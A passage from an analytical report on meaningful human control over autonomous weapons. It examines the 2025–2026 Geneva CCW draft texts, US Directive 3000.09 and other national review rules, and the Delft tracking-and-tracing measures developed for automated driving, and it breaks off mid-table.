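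The exceptions weaken human control less than their number suggests, because most of them only move a weapon from L2 to L3. Outside missile defence, a person must still approve each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also argued that a government could not loosen control on its own, because exceptions need international consent and whatever states fail to agree on stays at L1 or L2. They contrasted this with the ICRC's 2021 proposals, which also vary the requirements but have no strict default for weapons outside the prohibitions. They distrusted national weapon reviews for a similar reason, since each state could apply its own criteria and later change them.

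The need for states' consent may also loosen the requirement. The paper recommended its scheme partly because negotiable exceptions could win over states that thought a general requirement too restrictive. Those states would presumably make their exceptions a condition of signing.

All this makes a fairly good case for a uniform minimum. States could require a person to approve every attack, except in defence against incoming missiles and shells. Assessors would no longer have to agree on whether a desert is structured, and a wrong classification would do less harm. The drawback is that the minimum near the town would be L3 instead of L2, though the two are the same when only one vehicle is on the screen. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to uniform standards because any single level is too strict for some weapons or too loose for others. This counts against a fixed level for everything, but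 much less against a minimum, because states could add stricter rules for dangerous settings. Their own scheme already has something close to a minimum, because it nearly always excludes L5.

### "Context-appropriate" control in the Geneva draft

The Geneva experts also made control depend on the setting. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a binding instrument on "meaningful human control", but some major military powers resisted. By 8 November 2024, the experts' draft would prohibit the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025.

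The version of 18 December 2025, with which the 2026 sessions began, was softer. In it the GGE on LAWS wrote that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with the law and that states "should" ensure it. The draft listed five measures, among others that states might take:

- a "responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations;
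- effects that users can anticipate and control, including through limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements";
- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify "without human intervention";
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction;
- a "defined perimeter" and use only against "military objects".

These headings are useful to a reviewer, but the draft did not sort contexts into types or specify a level of control for any of them. A reviewer would learn that control must suit the setting, but not what a given setting requires. Because that measure uses "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer could also satisfy it without an off-switch.

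The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had meanwhile moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some delegations objected to the phrase because the law of armed conflict contains no such term. In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought this too weak. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present needs, not whether its wording already appears in the law.

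The July draft kept a requirement of human judgement and control, with four sub-paragraphs of measures, but dropped a limit on targets. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to again limit targets to objectives that are military by nature, a restriction the ICRC had found in the December text. The ICRC also repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

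In the final week, on 3 September, the Chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transfers, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis", while South Korea, France and Canada said they could accept it as it stood.

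Shortly before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, the Chair put on record how to read the definition of these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the second kind of targeting makes a weapon autonomous under the definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini had made nearly the same distinction between the row of tanks and the box on the map.

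At the same meeting, Türkiye said it understood the text's references to "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control. It also held that a system may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. That reading would permit much of L5. In the quoted phrase, "human" now describes only the judgment. The adjective "context-appropriate" may also have been removed, since neither Türkiye nor the Chair used it when describing the text.

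The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference, Russia said states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report understated the group's progress, but thought it was enough to start negotiations.

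By then more than 70 states supported the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

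But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. Relaying the Guardian's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) describes an all-night session that broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The conference then settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

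Amoroso and Tamburrini relied on the need for consensus to keep exceptions rare. If a treaty set their default, a state that blocked an exception would keep every weapon of that kind at L1 or L2. But until states agree on such a treaty, any state that blocks agreement prevents a common default, and each government still chooses the level for its own weapons.

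## Government reviews that work as control checklists

Government rules for approving weapons for development or use rarely mention meaningful human control. But officials who have to sign for a weapon need to know what it must be able to do, so the rules set conditions much like the criteria of Article 36 and the ICRC. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in US weapons since 2012. Its updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists what senior officials must verify before they approve an autonomous weapon.

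The resemblance is partly due to the same people working on both. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and Michael Horowitz was responsible for updating it a decade later. In 2015, the two wrote the list that derived its criteria from weapons already in service.

### Appropriate judgment

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

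The policy therefore permits autonomous weapons, although officials sometimes suggest otherwise. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That does not fit the directive's text, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no further operator intervention after activation, and then sets out how to get one approved. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, a standard that landmines also meet.

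Some of the directive's other conditions are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testers could set a munition to search 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes, jam its navigation, and see whether it stays inside those limits. This would test whether the weapon obeys its limits, but not whether the limits are tight. If a commander intends a weapon to search a whole province for a week and it does so, it meets the condition. Whether a commander should intend such a search depends on what the directive means by "appropriate".

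The directive similarly requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no number. The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and for concrete, testable requirements. The Geneva drafts do not name an official who must produce such thresholds.

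### Two rounds of approval

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve it before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises these officials.

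Before development, the officials verify that:

- the design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will keep its engagements within the intended time and area;
- its design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- safety features and cybersecurity minimise failures and their consequences;
- the developers have plans for realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures;
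- any AI will follow the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

At the fielding stage, developers must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate judgment, rather than relying on plans and designs as they could earlier. Test results replace test plans, and must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand, see the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. The lawyers must have finished their review.

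Article 36's questions for weapon reviewers cover much of the same ground but are more specific about targets. A reviewer using them must find out which civilian objects match the target profile, whereas the American reviewer must be satisfied that the design "accounts for" risks to non-targets. The directive's fielding list also omits the separate checks on non-targets and on time and area, so the officials who give final approval do not have to make either check on the finished weapon. This may just be untidy drafting, since another part of the directive requires testing to give confidence about time and area.

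A new version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures are substantially different. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so if a weapon's software changes every month, it is unclear which updates require another review.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive excludes some weapons, including unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, and mines, despite their record of harm to civilians.

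Four other groups come under the directive but do not need the senior signatures:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

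The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target objects. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and an interface that operators understand, but ordinary procurement officials decide whether they pass. An air defence battery like the one that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would normally be exempt.

To count as "supervised", a weapon must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When a fast missile flies in low, the operator of the ship's gun in the earlier example has about one second to intervene, which is too little time to stop the first shot. If that shot could bring down a friendly aircraft, the gun arguably fails the definition and should go to the three senior officials. The department presumably reads the definition more loosely, perhaps by counting the ability to stop a second burst. The exemption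 therefore depends on how much time operators have to intervene, but the directive does not require anyone to measure it.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the munition, even though the software that commands many drones will increasingly select the targets and decide when to strike. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover such software explicitly. This seems right, because reviewers could otherwise inspect the drones without ever examining the software that commands them.

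Finally, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

### The versions of 2012 and 2023, and the order to rewrite

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. The 2012 wording referred to intervention by "a human operator", according to a notice published at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), while the 2023 wording refers to "an operator". The meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

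Three less noticeable changes affect the criteria more. The 2012 version required weapons to finish engagements within the intended time, and the 2023 version added the intended area. The 2012 exemption for supervised defences covered only crewed platforms and installations, but the 2023 exemption also covers uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets if they lost contact with their operators, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version drops this rule. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need approval from three senior officials, so they can permit what was previously prohibited.

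The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

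The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator's ability to call off a strike would satisfy this definition, and an engineer's ability to correct the software a week after the strike might too. A criterion based on the definition would have to specify whether the correction must come before the harm.

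Senator Ruben Gallego told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that such a fast rewrite might weaken safeguards and endanger American troops and civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress should require by law a human role in decisions about force. His confidence is reasonable with regard to reliability but less reassuring about judgment, since a perfectly reliable munition can strike a farm lorry that matches its target profile.

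The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define the standard in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would put the review into law and require human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, manual fail-safes, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which assessors badly lack. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. NOTUS complained that the Senate text still did not describe appropriate human judgment, which is largely true. The draft lists the equipment a person would need but does not specify how much time or information would be enough.

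ARI has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. Five seconds is easy to test, but it is probably too short. By one account, Patriot operators in 2003 had 10 seconds to veto the computer's choice, and that did not save the aircraft. A minimum this low might do harm if designers treated it as sufficient.

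### What is known about actual reviews

Very little about these reviews is public. According to a study for the US Navy by the research organisation CNA, no weapon that needed the senior review had been submitted for one by the end of 2021, nine years after the directive appeared. DefenseScoop reporters repeatedly asked whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous weapons since the directive was revised, but officials declined to discuss specific systems (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop described the department as still "largely unforthcoming".

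Congress has given itself better access than outsiders have. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, submit a yearly report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons through 2029, and notify Congress of waivers. The reporting law, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires lists of every approved weapon and every waiver, with dates. Each waiver notice must give the reason and expected duration, though part of it may be classified. A member of a committee that receives these documents could therefore work out how often the department waives its own review. Outsiders don't have the information to do this or to tell whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon, and a refusal would be the best evidence that the criteria constrain decisions.

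More information is public about the department's AI principles, which every AI weapon must comply with. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the audit also found that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. An official who certifies that a weapon is consistent with the plan may therefore be checking it against unfinished requirements.

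Pressure for speed could also weaken a review even if its wording stays the same. In November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that runs the counter-drone effort. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews now also go through that task force's legal adviser before reaching the department's lawyers. The defensive exemptions probably cover many counter-drone weapons, so these ordinary approvals are the main check on them. The order may be justified, given how often unidentified drones now fly over American bases. But it gives officials a clear reason to approve requests, because they have to report delays and denials but not approvals.

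### The CNA study's 565 questions

The CNA study *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) tried to replace words like "appropriate" with something engineers could test. The team collected statements of risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including academic work, government papers, and material from campaign groups and think tanks. They turned each risk into a question, sorted the 565 questions into 13 dimensions, and validated the result.

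The dimensions are broader than most lists of criteria:

- **The mission:** whether autonomy is necessary, how long and over what area the system will operate, and whether protected people or objects are present.
- **The people:** how human and machine work together, what training everyone has, and whether a human is legally accountable at every moment.
- **The system:** whether users can adjust its degree of autonomy, how they keep command of it, and whether the tests were adequate.
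- **Language and records:** whether everyone uses the same terms, where the data and software came from, and what the system logged in operation.
- **Civil and natural rights,** for systems other than lethal autonomous weapons.

Two of these, the necessity of autonomy and the records, hardly appear in the earlier frameworks. To show that autonomy is necessary, a commander has to name a military advantage that justifies the extra risk. Fewer civilian casualties can count as such an advantage. The records let an investigator reconstruct why a weapon fired, and without them accountability is hard to enforce.

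Stumborg and colleagues meant the questions for procurement staff and commanders. Procurement staff would reword a question as a "shall statement", the form in which military contracts state requirements. To take an invented example, "Will the operator know if the munition leaves its assigned area?" might become "The system shall alert the operator within two seconds of leaving its assigned area." A contractor whose munition took six seconds to alert the operator would then have broken the contract. A commander would use the same question before a mission to check that the alerts are working that day and that someone is watching for them.

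Converting a question into a requirement is the most useful idea in the study because somebody has to choose a threshold. The "two seconds" wasn't in the question, so the procurement staff had to add it, and a court or an auditor can later ask why they chose it. But two offices can convert the same question differently, and one in a hurry could write "shall alert the operator" and leave out the time.

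Stumborg and colleagues also recommended making such features a mandatory performance requirement for every autonomous system. They wanted the department to maintain one standard list of questions and publish as much of it as possible. Publication would let an ally or a campaign group ask the same questions about another country's weapon.

A list of 565 questions is too long for a commander to work through before every mission, since at one minute each they would take nearly nine and a half hours. Staff would have to choose the relevant ones, and a unit under pressure might leave out the awkward ones. The length of each part also reflects how much people had written about a subject, not necessarily how much it contributes to control. Questions about protected people and objects fill about seven pages of the appendix, while those about mission duration and area fill about one. Simply counting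 satisfactory answers would therefore give the limits on time and area very little influence.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, two of which amount to criteria for control. One requires clear human responsibility for an AI system, with defined means of controlling it throughout its life. The other requires the relevant people to understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role. Each part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

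These British rules apply to AI, whereas the American directive applies to autonomy. A gun that runs on fixed if-then rules may not count as AI, even if it selects and attacks targets by itself. British controls on it would then come mainly from the separate legal review and ordinary safety rules. Britain's policy for weapons that select and attack targets is "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or only setting the weapon's parameters beforehand.

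Australia described its "system of control" to the Geneva experts in 2019. It treats control as something built up in layers, from law and design through testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures to an evaluation after use, rather than as a property that a weapon has or lacks. This is a fair description of how a professional army handles any weapon, and it corrects the habit of looking only at the moment of firing. But it is a weak test, because every weapon that Australia buys in the normal way will pass through these layers, and the description does not specify what result at any of them would show that human control was insufficient.

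| Rules | Explicit test | Evidence required | Who decides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment; engagements within the intended time and area | Realistic tests, training, usable interface, legal review | Three senior officials, twice; the Deputy Secretary can waive this | Rules public; approvals and waivers reported to Congress |
| CNA proposal | Up to 565 questions, reworded as requirements | Contract tests; answers before a mission | Procurement staff and commanders | Questions public |
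| Britain, JSP 936 | Five ethical principles, including responsibility and understanding | Ethical risk assessment, testing, legal review | Senior officers for responsible AI; higher approval for greater risk | Rules public; no routine publication of reviews |
| Australia's system of control | No single test; controls at every stage | Legal review, tests, training, targeting procedures | Different officials and commanders at each stage | Description public; no routine publication of reviews |

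None of the governments routinely publishes its review outcomes for particular weapons. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an enemy could exploit the conditions in which a sensor is unreliable. But a government could publish the permitted type of target, the maximum running time and the software version without revealing much that an enemy could use, and it could certainly publish how many weapons it had rejected.

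### Can national reviews hold the line?

The advocacy group Article 36 thinks government weapons reviews cannot ensure meaningful human control on their own, because reviewers may stretch the legal meaning of "attack" to suit new weapons. Each review would then start from the broader meaning that the previous one accepted.

Suppose reviewers approve a munition that searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes, and treat the search as one attack. Each later version increases both figures by half, and the reviewers approve it because it goes only somewhat beyond the last. The eighth new version searches about 256 square kilometres for eight and a half hours, yet the commander still makes only one legal judgment, at launch. Every reviewer has acted honestly, and the last can cite eight earlier approvals.

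The American directive partly protects against this. A modified weapon must be compared with the version senior officials last approved, so small changes cannot add up indefinitely without a new review. The glossary also limits how broadly "specific target group" can be read. The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, so an operator can't claim to have selected the target by choosing a model. But the directive does not prevent the officials from approving the changes at every review.

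States that oppose new rules reply that the law already applies to every weapon. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended use is unlawful now, and a review is the right place to find that out, because the reviewers have the test data and know how the armed forces will use the weapon. Britain and Australia have both argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient. The United States does not support a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, it argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. On this view, a general rule written by diplomats could prohibit weapons that are safer for civilians.

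The reply is persuasive about expertise. Nobody in Geneva could assess a particular sensor as well as the people who tested it, and a treaty would still need national reviewers to apply it. But the reply doesn't really address Article 36's complaint, which is about who sets the standard those reviewers apply. The directive's history supports that complaint. Between 2012 and 2023 the Pentagon widened an exemption and dropped its explicit rule on lost communications, and in 2026 the president ordered another rewrite within 90 days. No other state had to agree to any of this. The department can just as easily make the criteria stricter, as it did in 2023 by adding limits on area. A treaty would make the standard harder to change in either direction, but it would prevent loosening only if its wording were firmer than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The negotiators in Geneva spent much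 of 2025 and 2026 on "context-appropriate", which seems no firmer.

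## Tracking and tracing: measures of control developed for automated driving

Government reviews check whether a weapon passed its tests and whether its crew has the right training, but they do not try to measure control itself. The most sustained attempt to measure it comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Since 2017, philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers there have been turning one account of meaningful human control into scores and formulas, mostly for cars.

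The account itself came out of the debate over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, argued that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They proposed two conditions that any autonomous system must meet:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
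- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands their own moral responsibility for what it does.

The tracking and tracing conditions both derive from "guidance control", an idea that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the philosophy of free will. They hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding would have responded to a good reason to act differently. Tracing applies the first requirement to machines, and tracking applies the second.

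A landmine shows why tracing is not enough. The officer who lays it may know exactly how it works and accept full responsibility for it, which satisfies tracing. But the mine fails tracking because it responds only to weight on its pressure plate, while the officer wants it to stop soldiers and spare farmers.

A weapon could also meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. For example, a drone's software might learn from thousands of past strikes to pick the targets its commander would have picked. The drone would then track the commander's reasons, but neither the commander nor the programmers could explain how, or say when it would stop doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that such systems are not under meaningful human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be" (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025).

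Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine. A train passenger gets where they planned to go without choosing the train's speed. A Mars rover can do what its driver on Earth intends even though it responds 14 minutes late. People who never come near a machine can also have some control over it, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit and engineers build cars to obey it. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a synthesis of the Delft project, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) call this a control philosophy rather than a theory of operational control.

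This makes the account attractive for weapons that fly beyond radio range, but a ministry could also use it to claim that a weapon tracks society's reasons because its designers followed a directive, even if nobody on the battlefield knew what the weapon would do. Tracing rules out that claim only if the assessor requires the name of a specific person who understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it.

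### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, applied both conditions to three crashes in the United States. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and two months later another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California.

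They concluded that tracking failed in all three, because people wanted the cars to brake or swerve and the cars did neither in time. In the clearest case, Uber's, the car detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it had to brake. But its emergency braking was disabled, and it had no way to alert the distracted operator. By contrast, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Tesla owner who failed to see that the vehicle ahead had suddenly stopped. The Tesla braked by itself and prevented a collision, so it tracked the owner's reasons.

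Tracing failed because knowledge and responsibility belonged to different people. Drivers could be expected to know they would be blamed, but they could not stay attentive enough to do the job. Manufacturers understood their systems' limits well, but many used disclaimers to pass responsibility to the driver. Tracing is much easier to satisfy in an ordinary car, because a qualified driver knows both how the car handles and who will be held responsible for a crash.

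The finding on tracing is convincing, but the finding on tracking is less so because it relies on the outcome. Calvert and colleagues accept that an accident need not indicate a loss of control, and that human drivers might have crashed too. They also first state that none of the vehicles tracked human reasons, then later say that the vehicles might "in some sense" have tracked the driver's. Both statements can be true because a driver has several reasons at once. Someone who lets go of the wheel wants the car to drive, which it did, but also wants to arrive alive.

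### Ordering reasons from plans to pedal movements

Two of the group's philosophers, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, dealt with this by placing reasons on a "proximity scale". As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, a proximal reason is simple and close in time to what the system does, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and complex, such as the plan to get home or, further away, a society's laws and norms. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, and governments the most distal ones. The scale only ranks reasons, so it cannot show that one is twice as distant as another.

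On this scale, the Tesla in the 2016 crash tracked its driver's proximal reasons but not a distal one. It would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal. But it could not recognise that the driver had stopped supervising and still wanted to arrive safely, or respond by slowing down and stopping at the roadside. More automation would therefore have increased human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI systems that carry out tasks for people, whose proximal tracking can be "impeccable" while their distal tracking fails.

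Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a rule for designers, under which the system should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. A car would then obey a driver's wish to speed up, but only within the speed limit. They recognised that other rules could give users more freedom.

Applied to weapons, the rule that more distal reasons prevail over more proximal ones would rightly block an operator's order to strike a hospital, because the law is a more distal reason than the order. But if an operator ordered the weapon to abort an attack on a radar, the commander's plan to destroy the radar would be the more distal reason, and the weapon would continue. A military version would need an exception under which an order to stop overrides any plan to attack.

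### What a supervisor has to be able to do

Tracing depends on what people can do, and the project's psychologists tried to set that out for drivers. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard division of behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like steering. Rule-based behaviour applies a learned rule, like giving way at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar situation.

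They used European standards for driver skills and road rules to work out how much of each kind a driver needs at each level of automation. The levels come from the engineering body SAE and run from 0, with no automation, to 5, with no need for a driver. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request.

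Heikoop and colleagues found that as automation increases, the need for skill- and rule-based behaviour falls quickly and unevenly, while the need for knowledge-based behaviour grows. The 2022 synthesis places the critical gap around level 3, where drivers practise driving less but still have to step in when the car meets something it cannot handle.

Similarly, the Patriot crew in the Tornado case was trained in rule-based behaviour but faced a decision that required knowledge-based reasoning. An assessor could use the three categories to check whether a crew's training matches the decisions left to it.

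The framework counts required tasks but does not measure how well people perform them. The project gathered less evidence on performance than planned because the pandemic reduced a large simulator study to two studies with one participant each. A focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners pointed out that no one was, or felt, responsible for making sure that buyers understood their cars' assistance features. The examiners also urged against making monitoring a key task for drivers, because it takes extensive training and suits only some people.

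### Scoring tracing

Santoni de Sio and colleagues set out a scoring procedure for tracing called the "evaluation cascade". The assessor scores each person involved on a six-point scale, up to a maximum of 5, for four aspects in a fixed order:

- **A:** the exercise of operational control;
- **B:** the involvement of a human;
- **C:** the person's ability to understand and use the system;
- **D:** the person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

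The assessor then works down the list:

1. For aspect A, take the highest score that anyone received. This is the running score.
2. For aspect B, again take the highest score that anyone received. Compare it with the running score and keep the lower of the two.
3. Do the same for C and then for D. The running score after D is the final result.

From the second aspect onwards, the calculation is therefore:

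running score = min(previous running score, highest score on this aspect)

The synthesis reports one application, to a car that either a person or the automated system can drive. It scored 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D, so the running score fell from 5 to 4 to 2 and stayed there, giving a final score of 2 out of 5.

A low score at any step limits everything after it. Even if someone had fully understood their responsibility and scored 5 on the last aspect, the car's total would still have been 2. If nobody had understood the system at all, the total would have been zero. This seems right, because a strong sense of responsibility does not help a driver who cannot work the car.

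Taking the highest score among the people is harder to defend. The table uses invented scores for a driver who accepts responsibility but understands the car poorly, and an engineer who understands the car but accepts hardly any responsibility.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
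| C: understanding and use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: moral responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car thus scores 4 out of 5 even though it has the same split between knowledge and responsibility that left a gap in the three crashes. But the synthesis defines the tracing condition as requiring at least one agent who has both. A procedure consistent with this definition would take each person's lower score on C and D, which is 2 for the driver and 1 for the engineer, and then use the higher of these, giving the car a 2.

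If aspect A, the first step of the cascade, counts only operation by a person, a munition out of radio contact scores zero on it and therefore zero overall, although the theory allows a person to have control without operating the weapon. Before using the cascade on weapons, an assessor would also have to give credit for operation by the machine or drop the step.

### Putting numbers on tracking

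In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) attempted to describe tracking and tracing mathematically. They treat control as a ratio, so a vehicle can be more or less under control. They divide tracking into the reasons that could influence the vehicle and the people who hold them, from the driver to society at large. They divide tracing into knowledge and capacity on one side and moral awareness on the other.

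They then quantified one narrow case, an automated car overtaking a cyclist on a city street in ordinary weather. According to the 2022 synthesis, the simulated car learns to overtake while optimising for traffic safety and a timely arrival. Calvert and Mecacci thought a full description was not feasible, because describing even society's values would take extensive research and the result would cover only a small part of reality. They relied on assumptions in the equations where evidence was missing, for instance on how moral responsibility influences behaviour. The demonstration shows that engineers can optimise a car for reasons that someone has specified, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting numbers measure control.

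A calculation much simpler than theirs, with invented figures, shows the main difficulty. Let *s* be how well a manoeuvre serves the cyclist's safety, from 0 to 1, and let *t* be how well it serves the driver's wish to arrive on time. Let *w* be the weight on safety, also from 0 to 1. Then:

score = w × s + (1 − w) × t

| Manoeuvre | s | t | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.9 |
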